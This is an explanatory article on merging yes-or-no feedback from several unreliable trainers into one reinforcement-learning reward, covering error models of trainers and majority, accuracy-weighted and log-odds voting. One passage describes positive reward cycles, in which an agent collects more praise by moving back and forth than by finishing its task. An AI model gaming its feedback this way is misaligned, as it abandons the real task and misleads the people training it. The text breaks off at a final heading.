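# Combining yes-or-no feedback from several unreliable human trainers into one reward for reinforcement learning

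## Learning from a trainer's yes or no when rewards are rare

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns a task by trying actions in an *environment* and receiving numbers, called *rewards*, that grade the results. In most applications, a programmer writes the rule that sets the rewards. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, the *trainer*, watches the agent and judges what it does, often with only "good" or "bad". People make mistakes, and an agent that takes its rewards from a person also learns from that person's mistakes. One remedy is to ask several people and merge their answers into a single reward, but nobody knows in advance which of them to believe.

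### A grid with a cliff

*MTIRL* (Multi-Trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning; Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) tested a system of this kind on a board of 10 by 10 cells, which serves as a running example here. The agent begins each attempt, or *episode*, in a random cell. One cell is the goal, and some others are cliffs. Stepping onto a cliff kills the agent and ends the episode. An episode also ends after 200 moves.

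The *state* is the agent's situation, which on this board is the cell it stands in. An *action* is a move it can make there, which in the usual version of the game is one step up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. Learning means improving the policy until the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

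"Over time" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward much later need not count equally. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets the exchange rate. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total it tries to maximise is

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth move is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the first move. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters.

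The *action value* Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with good estimates of these values can choose its moves well by taking whichever of the four moves in its cell has the highest estimate. On a board this small, the estimates fit in a table with at most 400 entries (100 cells times four moves). The entries usually start at zero.

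SARSA, the learning algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, corrects one entry of the table after each move. Its name spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, and α is a step size that controls how far each correction goes. Suppose the agent steps right from some cell, the current estimate for that move is 0.2, the reward is 0, and the estimate for the move it will make next is 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the bracket comes to 0 + 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34. Half of that goes onto the old estimate, and the entry rises from 0.2 to 0.37. No reward arrived on this move. The entry rose anyway, because the move led somewhere that already looked promising.

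### Why a rare reward teaches so little

Through that last feature, a reward at the goal eventually affects the entries for moves made far from it, but slowly, because the information spreads by only one cell per success. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and the table starts at zero. The first time the agent reaches the goal, only the entry for its final move changes, to 0.5. If it takes the same route in a second episode, the entry for the move before that becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and in a third episode the entry one move further back becomes about 0.10.

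An agent must succeed at least once before it can learn from a *sparse reward*, which is zero almost everywhere and appears only at rare events such as reaching a goal. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-Reward Domains*, call an environment sparse if an agent that picks every action with equal probability has next to no chance of seeing a reward. Usually this is because the reward is far away, as on the grid, but a nearby reward that exists only for a moment has the same effect.

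An agent moving at random is very unlikely to reach the goal. If the start and goal are in opposite corners, the shortest route takes 18 moves. Only 48,620 of the nearly 69 billion possible 18-move sequences are shortest routes, so a random agent follows one about once in 1.4 million tries. It could also arrive by a longer route, but on an empty board of this size that takes more than 500 moves on average, well past the limit of 200. This board also has cliffs, and if even one random move in twenty ended on a cliff, the agent would survive 200 moves only about once in 28,500 episodes.

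Until the agent reaches the goal, every update is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The values in the table all stay at zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer any move. It keeps moving at random and keeps failing to find the goal. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe this as trying to maximise a flat function, which has no slope to climb. Their standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which DQN, a 2015 learning program that did well on many other Atari games, never scored a point during training.

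Some agents can learn alone even when rewards are sparse. Researchers have since found methods that need no trainer, such as giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, or starting it next to the goal and gradually moving the start further away. By 2023 the best general methods scored around 11,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent with enough time would also find the goal on a 10-by-10 grid. The grid is useful because one can see everything that happens on it, not because it is hard.

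### A trainer who answers after every move

Now suppose a trainer who can see the whole board watches the agent, and "good" counts as a reward of +1 and "bad" as −1. The agent first steps towards a cliff. The trainer says "bad", and the entry for that move drops at once from 0 to −0.5. The agent then steps away and the trainer says "good", which raises the entry for that second move to 0.5 if the following move still has a value of zero. The agent has learned something about both moves without reaching either the goal or the cliff.

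In the experiment by Guo and colleagues the trainers' rewards replaced the environment's own rewards altogether. This has an important consequence. No later payment at the goal can correct a trainer who was wrong, because whatever the agent learns about the board it learns from the trainers. (The trainers in this experiment were programs and not people. Guo and colleagues first trained a SARSA agent until its table settled, and then used that table to stand in for human judgement.)

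An agent that treats praise as a reward to accumulate can earn more by never reaching its goal. Suppose the agent is three moves from the goal, and the trainer praises each step forward but says nothing about steps backward. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + …, or about 5.26. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier research found such "positive reward cycles" often enough that many researchers now interpret feedback as a comment on the agent's behaviour rather than a reward to accumulate. A trainer can remove the incentive to go back and forth by saying "bad" to every backward step, since the cycle then earns only 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53. But this works only if the trainer is reliable. Guo and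 colleagues set their limit of 200 moves partly because wrong feedback so easily sends the agent round in circles.

### Where the idea came from

Knox and Stone (2008) tested TAMER, the best-known early version of training by approval, on the puzzle game Tetris. Their agent fitted a model to the trainer's signals, used it to predict how the trainer would respond to each possible placement of the falling piece, and chose the placement with the highest prediction, without adding up rewards. Whenever the trainer's actual signal differed from the prediction, the agent adjusted the model's weights to reduce the gap. It treated silence as no data. The University of Texas at Austin, where both worked, describes the choice rule in its account of the project as using a discount factor of 0. The reasoning was that the trainer has already considered the long-run consequences, so the agent need not.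 The rule also prevents the loop in the example above, because the agent considers only the trainer's next response.

By its third game, the TAMER agent cleared about 66 lines on average. Of the self-taught programs that Knox and Stone listed for comparison, the quickest starter cleared about 5 lines at that stage, and the rest were still playing at random. But TAMER's third game was also its best, whereas one of the self-taught programs went on to clear more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. The comparison is rough because the programs came from different publications, but it shows clearly enough that the human trainer helped the agent improve quickly at first and that, in this case, the agent peaked at a much lower score.

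Learning from a crowd is older still. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a software agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and let anyone there reward or punish it for actions such as proposing a topic or introducing two users to each other. From May to October 2000 the agent took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. Users contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. Some rewarded the agent for remarks unrelated to the part that was learning, which added error to the data. The average reward fell over the five months, but Isbell and colleagues warn against taking that as failure, since satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback and others got bored.

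Cobot kept a separate set of values for each user and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room, partly to stop a few very active users from dominating the agent. That was sensible for a chat room, where people can like different topics without anyone being mistaken. The method does not carry over to the grid, because there is a correct answer to whether a step leads towards a cliff. If four trainers say "good" and one says "bad", somebody is wrong. Guo and colleagues call MTIRL the first interactive system to combine advice from several trainers, which seems slightly overstated given Cobot. MTIRL differs from Cobot in treating the trainers' votes as evidence about a fact.

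### Other ways to tell an agent what to do

A trainer who calls a single action "good" or "bad" is giving *binary feedback*, one of several kinds of input a trainer could supply. For example, an agent might be in a cell with a cliff to its right and the goal somewhere above. With binary feedback, the trainer waits for the agent to move and then approves or disapproves. A trainer who gives a *numerical score* might rate the same move −8 on a scale from −10 to 10, which also conveys how bad it was. In a *demonstration*, the trainer takes the controls and moves the agent upwards. *Advice* is a rule about what to do under some condition, such as "if there is a cliff beside you, go up". In a *comparison*, the trainer picks the better of two behaviours, which might be two whole walks across the board.

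These kinds of feedback differ in how much they convey. A "bad" rules out one of four moves, while a demonstration shows the right one. A comparison can leave even more open, because both walks may have been poor and the verdict does not reveal which step made the difference. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that pairwise comparison has nevertheless become so common in training language models that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from preferences. Methods for merging good-or-bad votes on single actions do not automatically apply to comparisons.

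The richer forms also require more of the trainer. Knox and Stone point out that a person can often tell that an agent did badly without being able to say why, which makes advice hard to give. They add that most people can judge some tasks they can't demonstrate, such as flying a simulated helicopter. They also hold that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one, which is plausible, but they present it as an intuition and do not test it. Guo and colleagues chose binary feedback to keep the load on trainers low, and because they expected errors in it to be easier to correct than errors in a score.

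### Why one trainer may not be enough

A trainer's *accuracy* is the probability that a given judgement is correct. If a trainer with 90% accuracy labelled all 400 combinations of cell and move on the board, about 40 of the labels would be wrong, and their effect would depend heavily on where they fell. A wrong label in an open corner makes the agent take a detour. At the only gap between two cliffs, a "bad" for the correct move can prevent the agent from reaching the goal. Guo and colleagues give this danger at critical states as their main reason for wanting more than one trainer. Outside the grid, they mention investment decisions, where nobody has perfect knowledge of the market, and medical treatment, where they would rather train an agent on the experience of several doctors than on that of one.

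Asking the same trainer twice helps catch slips of attention but not misunderstandings, because a trainer who has misread the board will misread it again. Asking other trainers may help, since even if they also misread the board, they may not all do so in the same place.

Using several trainers means combining their votes on each move into one verdict. A majority vote is the simplest method, but if some trainers are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. Weighting the votes this way requires estimating each trainer's accuracy, and on a board where the environment gives no reward, there are no known correct answers to check the votes against. Some combined verdicts will still be wrong, so the system also needs a way to find and correct mistakes after the agent has begun to learn from them. This matters most when the system saves trainers' time by storing each verdict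 and reusing it whenever the agent makes the same move from the same cell. An early mistake, made when the system had the least information about its trainers, will then be repeated every time until something prompts a review.

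## What a yes or no means, and how people get it wrong

We can't call a trainer's verdict a mistake without knowing which question the trainer was answering. A "yes" might mean that the agent took the best available action, that the action was acceptable, or that the agent did better than usual. The trainer may also have waited to see what happened next and judged the result.

### One move, several verdicts

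Suppose the agent on the 10-by-10 grid is three moves from the goal and steps right, starting a five-move detour. The shortest route starts with a step up, and there is a cliff to the left.

A trainer who praises only the best move calls the step to the right "bad". A trainer who accepts any move that leaves the agent alive and able to reach the goal calls it "good". A trainer who looks for improvement says "good" if the agent had been walking off the cliff and "bad" if it had been going up. A trainer who judges by results says "good" if the agent then reaches the goal and "bad" if it falls off another cliff two moves later.

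With simulated trainers like those of Guo and colleagues, the programmer decides what "good" means, but people bring their own reading. Two people with different readings can contradict each other without either making a mistake, and a method that treats their votes as answers to one question will still count one of them as wrong. (People may also want the agent to do different things, which is a separate problem.)

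### Praise for improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour round them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from punishments such as scolding to rewards such as treats.

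The researchers scripted the dog to behave as described for two episodes and then, in the third, to take the alright route whatever it had done before, so all participants judged the same first step. The average response was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the "bad" group differed significantly from the other two.

So past behaviour affects the verdict. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the *advantage* of an action,

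A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its usual policy. To apply this to the step right, let reaching the goal be worth 1, let the discount factor be 0.9, and let the agent play well everywhere else. Going up is then worth 0.9² = 0.81, going right 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and going left 0. If the agent nearly always goes left, V is close to 0 and the step right has an advantage of about 0.66. If the agent nearly always goes up, V is close to 0.81 and the same step has an advantage of about −0.15. Even the best move loses its praise in time, because the advantage of going up shrinks from 0.81 to zero as the agent learns to do it every time.

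That would explain why trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, although they may just get tired. The formula fits the dog experiment less well. In the third episode, the alright dog did what it had always done, which has an advantage of zero, yet it received the harshest average response. The instructions asked for the fastest route, so some participants may have compared its step with the best one available. Participants also disagreed within groups. The median response to the formerly bad dog was 24, far above the average of 9.8, so some people must have punished an improvement that others praised.

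MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on the idea and called it *COACH* (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It doesn't add up feedback as reward. It uses each judgement f to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to adjust θ to make that action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from being favoured merely because the agent takes them more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy settles at a point where no small change would improve it. A real trainer cannot see the agent's policy and must estimate it by watching. The researchers nevertheless used COACH to teach five behaviours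 to a small wheeled robot.

Feedback that depends on the agent's current behavior becomes a problem when a system stores it, because a label that was right when the trainer gave it can go out of date. If the trainer says "good" when the agent steps right instead of walking off the cliff, the stored label will keep rewarding that detour long after the agent could have learned the better route, which is to go up.

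### The fixed-accuracy model

The standard model of a fallible trainer sets all this aside. It takes every move to be either good or bad and gives trainer i a single accuracy pᵢ:

P(says "good" | the move is good) = P(says "bad" | the move is bad) = pᵢ

In the model, a trainer's accuracy is the same for praise and criticism, is the same for easy and hard moves, and does not change over time. Trainers' mistakes are also independent, so once we know whether a move was good, learning that one trainer misjudged it does not change the probability that another did too.

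The model is a reasonable start when the right answer is obvious. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual dog to run from the middle of the screen to whichever edge a rat was approaching from. The rat could come from any of 12 points around the edges, and the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers estimated that volunteers got 8.5% of their explicit responses wrong on average, and that paid workers in a later study got 3.4% wrong. One participant reported hitting the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with timing. A trainer with 90% accuracy is therefore plausible on a task like this.

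### When silence is an answer

The fixed-accuracy model has no place for silence, and people who watch an agent often say nothing. Loftin and colleagues handle this with three numbers. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if the move seemed right, and with probability μ⁻ if it seemed wrong. The chance of silence is

after a correct move: (1 − ε) μ⁺ + ε μ⁻

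after an incorrect move: ε μ⁺ + (1 − ε) μ⁻

A trainer who rewards freely but seldom punishes might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This trainer stays silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of incorrect ones. If a move had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, silence lowers that chance to 14%. Silence from a trainer with the opposite habit raises it to 86%. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence doesn't change the chance that the move was right.

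Trainers differ in which moves they respond to. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainer usually responded to correct moves but not to incorrect ones. In 93 the trainer usually responded to both, in 6 mainly to mistakes, and in 3 the trainer was mostly silent. The researchers had sought out dog trainers, many of whom learn to withhold treats rather than punish, so these proportions won't hold everywhere. In three later studies with paid workers, trainers often responded to both kinds of move in about 86% of sessions. Trainers also changed habits between the first and second halves of about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, most often because someone who had mainly given rewards began to punish mistakes as well.

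Loftin and colleagues developed two algorithms from the model. *SABL* (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) uses the formulas above to update the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants, but someone has to set μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. *I-SABL* infers both values. Where explicit responses have already made the right action fairly clear, it can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions, and use that pattern to interpret silences elsewhere.

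In the first volunteer study, which 71 people completed, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged feedback as +1 and −1. The researchers had set μ⁺ equal to μ⁻, which makes SABL ignore silence, so silence cannot explain the gain. The second study, with 26 people, is a better test of learning from silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Most of those trainers seldom punished, which is when I-SABL can help most.

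Guessing wrong about what a trainer's silence means does more harm than ignoring silence. On a 15-by-15 grid with a simulated trainer who mainly rewarded, I-SABL needed about 69 steps to identify the right policy, and SABL needed about 153 when it ignored silence. When the researchers set SABL to assume that the trainer mainly punished, it failed in most runs. When nobody knows the trainers' habits, treating silence as a missing vote looks like the safer default.

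### Late answers and hard moves

People can also be far less accurate than they were with the dog and the rat. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 university students to help an agent with Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Ten students could approve or disapprove of the car's last action, and the other ten could recommend its next one. Both groups started with half a second per step to answer and could adjust this during the experiment.

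The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the yes-or-no verdicts. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the verdicts cannot have been right much more than half the time, which is the accuracy of a coin toss. The researchers scored answers against the optimal action, so some of these errors may have come from students who approved of any acceptable action.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that late answers explain much of the gap. MacGlashan and colleagues give the usual delay in human feedback as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so a slow "no" can easily be applied to the next action. An untrained agent has often switched to a different action by then, so the "no" counts against the wrong one. But the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late recommendation is often still correct. This explanation is plausible, but Bignold and colleagues did not vary the delay to test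 it.

Suppose a trainer on the grid has 90% accuracy, but one answer in five arrives late and is credited to the next move, where it is right only half the time. The trainer's effective accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. COACH handles delay by crediting feedback to an earlier decision. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a normal human delay spans roughly 6 to 24 decisions. An agent on a grid can avoid the problem by waiting for the answer before it moves again.

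Some moves are hard to judge even without a delay. In the Mountain Car study, the students who recommended actions made most of their errors in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes. If people tend to make mistakes in the same places, their errors are not independent, even if they never talk to each other.

Suppose each of two trainers has 98% accuracy on five-sixths of all moves and 50% on the rest, which are the hard ones. Their average accuracy is 90%, and the fixed-accuracy model predicts that both will be wrong on 1% of moves, but both will be wrong on about 4.2%, nearly all of them hard moves. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than the model implies.

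### Near misses and lucky moves

A move may be hard to judge because it is nearly as good as the best one, or because a poor choice happened to turn out well. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, give the example of poker, where a bad play can win a large pot and earn praise. In their model, the probability of praise falls gradually with the distance d between the agent's action and the one the trainer prefers:

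P(says "good") = μ⁺ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here μ⁺ is the probability of praise for the preferred action, and σ controls how tolerant the trainer is. The probability of "bad" rises with distance from the preferred action in a similar way, and the trainer otherwise stays silent. With μ⁺ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the preferred action earns praise 90% of the time, its nearest neighbour about 55% and the one after that about 12%. If only the preferred action counts as correct, this trainer wrongly praises the nearest neighbour more than half the time.

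He and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates both the preferred action and σ, and tested it in two studies with 40 people each. In the first, trainers taught a virtual dog where to wait for a rat whose position varied at random, so the second-best spot sometimes worked. In the second, students taught a lamp with ten brightness levels which level they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. The new algorithm needed an average of 5.96 steps per situation, compared with 8.21 for I-SABL. Students who set the lamp themselves needed 7.85, because they often had to compare several levels before they knew which one they liked.

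These results show that allowing for near misses can speed up learning. They don't show that people follow this curve, since He and colleagues compared learning results and did not report how often people praised each level. The algorithm also outperformed the others with simulated trainers whose response probabilities were random, except that the best action was always the most likely to earn praise and the least likely to earn criticism, so it may simply be more robust to unusual trainers. It also requires a measure of distance between actions. There is an obvious one for brightness levels but not for "up" and "right", so the grid would need a substitute, such as the number of extra moves each choice adds.

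### Generous trainers and changing standards

A single accuracy figure also hides any tendency to prefer one answer. In the Mountain Car study, 66% of the trainers' answers were positive, and every trainer approved more often than not. Bignold and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards praise, consistent with earlier research. But they compare the figure with 50%, and an agent that acts well two-thirds of the time should get about 66% approval from fair trainers. We can't tell how much of the praise was bias without knowing how often the car acted well.

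The bias would matter if it were real. Suppose a generous trainer says "good" to 95% of good moves and to 40% of bad ones, and half of all moves are good. The trainer is right 77.5% of the time overall, but a "good" is right only about 70% of the time and a "bad" about 92%. A system that gives both answers the same weight will therefore overweight the praise and underweight the criticism.

People's standards also shift over time. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 paid online workers short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Each worker saw 100 clips and then, without being told, the same 100 again. They all worked at their own pace.

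The yes-or-no group gave a clip the same verdict both times in 76.3% of cases. If every worker had the same fixed accuracy p and made fresh, independent errors on the second viewing, the agreement rate would be p² + (1 − p)², so p would be about 86%. The true accuracy could well be lower, because a worker who makes the same mistake twice still counts as consistent. Some of the inconsistency came from workers changing their standards. Of the 45 workers, 23 became more generous in the second round, 10 became stricter and 12 stayed about the same. The change was statistically significant for 15 workers. All this happened within half an hour, on a task the researchers chose because it was easy to understand.

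### Yes-or-no answers against scores

Scores are a possible alternative to such unsteady yes-or-no answers because they let a trainer mark a near miss as a near miss. Yu and colleagues argue that researchers have underrated scores. However, in the 2024 journal version of their work, Guo and colleagues report that a binary reward outperformed rewards based on rankings, scores and state values (estimates of how promising the agent's position is).

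In their own data, workers who gave scores repeated the exact score only 25.2% of the time, much less often than workers repeated a "good" or "bad". If scores up to two points apart count as agreement, the figure rises to 77.7%, about the same as for "good" and "bad". On a scale from 0 to 10, random scores would fall that close only about 40% of the time, whereas random yes-or-no answers would match 50% of the time, so by this measure the scores exceed chance by more.

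Yu and colleagues also compared how well scores and yes-or-no answers tracked an action's value, its rank among the alternatives and its advantage, three quantities that learning algorithms try to recover from feedback. They found no significant difference, but with 45 people in each group, they could have missed a modest one. Scoring took just under 30 minutes, and giving yes-or-no answers took a little over 29. This is some evidence against the view that yes-or-no feedback saves the trainer effort, although people can work harder without taking longer.

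The strongest evidence for scores comes from a test of *STEADY*, a filter by Yu and colleagues. It sorts a person's scores into a higher "good" group and a lower "bad" group, and gives more weight to scores further from the opposite group. The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and measured the reward it earned on the button task, where totals could range from −50 to 14. Compared with agents trained on yes-or-no answers, agents trained on filtered scores earned 4.22 more on average, and agents trained on raw scores earned about 0.9 less.

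Both sides could therefore be right, since raw scores may do worse than yes-or-no answers and filtered scores may do better. But the evidence for the filter comes from one simple task and one learning algorithm, and the researchers tested the filter on the same feedback that led them to design it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six kinds of feedback in a wide range of environments, but the feedback is simulated, so the comparison does not show how accurately people give each kind.

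Yu and colleagues trained each agent on one person's feedback. Scores become harder to use when several people contribute, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. On average, a worker's mix of answers differed significantly from that of 84% of the other workers in the score group, compared with 58% in the yes-or-no group. Pooling scores requires estimating how each person uses the whole scale before averaging them. Pooling yes-or-no answers requires estimating only where each person draws the line between good and bad, though judging by the 58% figure, people seem to draw it in quite different places.

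## Combining votes when each trainer's accuracy is known

Suppose the system has each trainer's true accuracy. (Estimating accuracies without an answer key is a separate problem.) After the agent on the grid makes a move, several trainers say "good" or "bad", and the system must combine their answers into one verdict, the *aggregated label*. Even when the accuracies are known, different methods of combining the same votes can give opposite verdicts.

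### One trainer, one vote

Majority voting makes no use of the list. The best-known argument for it is the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If all trainers have the same accuracy, above one half, and err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right the more trainers there are, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. (The theorem takes odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties.)

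If five independent trainers each have accuracy 0.7, all five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.360, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 0.309. The majority is right in all these cases, so its accuracy is their sum, 83.7%. A majority vote would be 78.4% accurate with three such trainers and 90.1% accurate with nine.

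Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the premises behind this result. One is that exactly one of two options is correct, which fails if the trainers mean different things by "good". Another is that all trainers have the same accuracy. Large groups don't need this premise, since an average accuracy above one half is enough, but it matters in small groups. For example, three trainers with accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time because the two poor trainers can outvote the perfect one.

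Accuracy must also be above one half. The majority of five trainers at 0.3 is right only 16.3% of the time, and adding more trainers like them makes it worse. Grofman and colleagues also assume that "good" and "bad" are equally likely before anyone votes. The 83.7% figure holds without this assumption if trainers judge good and bad moves equally well, but the majority may no longer be the best guide. The remaining assumption, independence, is the hardest to satisfy with real people.

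### What each vote is worth

The first step is to calculate the probability of a particular set of votes from the trainers' accuracies. In the fixed-accuracy model the trainers err independently, so this probability is a product with one factor per trainer, pᵢ if the trainer is right and 1 − pᵢ if the trainer is wrong.

Let π be the probability that the move is good before anyone votes. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence, then gives the odds after the votes:

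P(good | votes) / P(bad | votes) = π/(1 − π) × ∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) × ∏ (1 − pⱼ)/pⱼ

where the first product runs over the trainers who said "good" and the second over those who said "bad". Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln odds = ln[π/(1 − π)] + (sum of wᵢ over "good" votes) − (sum of wⱼ over "bad" votes)

with wᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]

If the total is above zero, the move is probably good. The weight wᵢ is the trainer's *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that the trainer is right. No other rule based on the same votes can be right more often, because this one picks the more likely answer for every possible set of votes.

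A trainer with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of ln 1 = 0, so that trainer's vote has no effect. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a "bad" from that trainer is evidence that the move was good. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) reports this effect in a small version of Pac-Man with simulated trainers. Once the system had estimated the trainer's accuracy, a trainer with an accuracy of 0.2 helped the agent about as much as one with an accuracy of 0.8.

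Several people discovered the log-odds rule. The usual references are Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Shapley proved the rule in 1979 and later learned that the same mathematics had already appeared in work on pattern recognition and automata.

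Shapley and Grofman illustrate the gain from weighting votes with a group of five whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. An unweighted majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone (90%). With log-odds weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. Under these weights, the two best members decide the result when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

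A trainer's weight depends only on that trainer's accuracy, but how much the trainer's vote affects the result also depends on the other trainers' weights. If three trainers have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third trainer's weight (0.85) exceeds the other two combined (0.20 and 0.41), so the best rule is to follow the third trainer and ignore the other two. If the first trainer's accuracy improves to 0.65, that trainer's weight rises to 0.62. The first two trainers can then outvote the third, and the best rule becomes a simple majority vote.

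*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) proves that the rule's probability of error is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (pᵢ − ½)wᵢ over all trainers. Each trainer's term in Φ gives a rough idea of how much that trainer adds. A trainer at 0.9 adds 0.88, about as much as five trainers at 0.7 or 22 at 0.6. The bound is loose for small groups. For five trainers at 0.7, it limits the probability of error to 65%, but the true figure is 16.3%. It actually takes nine trainers at 0.7 to match one at 0.9.

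### Five trainers and three rules

For example, five trainers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 judge a move that was equally likely to be good or bad before they voted. The first says "good" and the other four say "bad".

| Accuracy | Vote | Weight in a majority vote | Weight by accuracy | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | good | 1 | 0.9 | 2.197 |
| 0.7 | bad | 1 | 0.7 | 0.847 |
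| 0.7 | bad | 1 | 0.7 | 0.847 |
| 0.6 | bad | 1 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| 0.3 | bad | 1 | 0.3 | −0.847 |

Majority voting gives "bad", by four votes to one. *Accuracy-weighted voting* adds up the accuracies on each side. The share for "good" is 0.9/3.2, or 0.281, so the result is also "bad". The log-odds rule gives "good", because the total for "good" is 2.197 and the total for "bad" is 0.847 + 0.847 + 0.405 − 0.847 = 1.253. The difference of 0.944 corresponds to odds of about 2.57 to 1, or a probability of 0.72 that the move was good.

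The direct calculation gives the same answer. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.02268 if the move was good and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.00882 if it was bad. The first number is 72% of their sum.

Over all the votes these five trainers could cast, the majority is right 77.1% of the time. Accuracy-weighted voting is right 82.0% of the time if a coin toss settles ties, and the log-odds rule is right 91.1% of the time. The first trainer alone is right 90% of the time, so majority voting and accuracy-weighted voting are both less accurate than following the first trainer and ignoring the other four.

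Adding accuracies gives the wrong weights because a trainer's weight should be zero at an accuracy of 0.5, not at 0. A trainer who tosses a coin has an accuracy of 0.5 and gets more than half the weight of the best trainer in the example. The trainer at 0.3 also gets a positive weight, although their "bad" should count in favour of the move. Adding accuracies also gives too little extra weight to the most accurate trainers. Two trainers at 0.6 outvote one at 0.9 when their accuracies are added (1.2 against 0.9), but with log-odds it takes six.

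The share is also not a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1. If a single trainer with 60% accuracy answers "good", the share for "good" is 0.6/0.6 = 1, while Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.6.

Subtracting one half from each accuracy fixes much of this problem. The weights become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, and "good" wins by 0.4 to 0.3. Berend and Kontorovich study this rule and point out that p − ½ is, up to a constant factor, the straight-line approximation to the log-odds near p = ½. The weight still rises too slowly for very accurate trainers, so the rule can't take advantage of a single outstanding trainer as log-odds weights can.

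The accuracy-weighted share can be useful when the accuracies are guesses, because no single guess can dominate the vote. MTIRL blends this share with the Bayes probability, relying more on the share while its accuracy estimates are poor.

### Wrong accuracy figures

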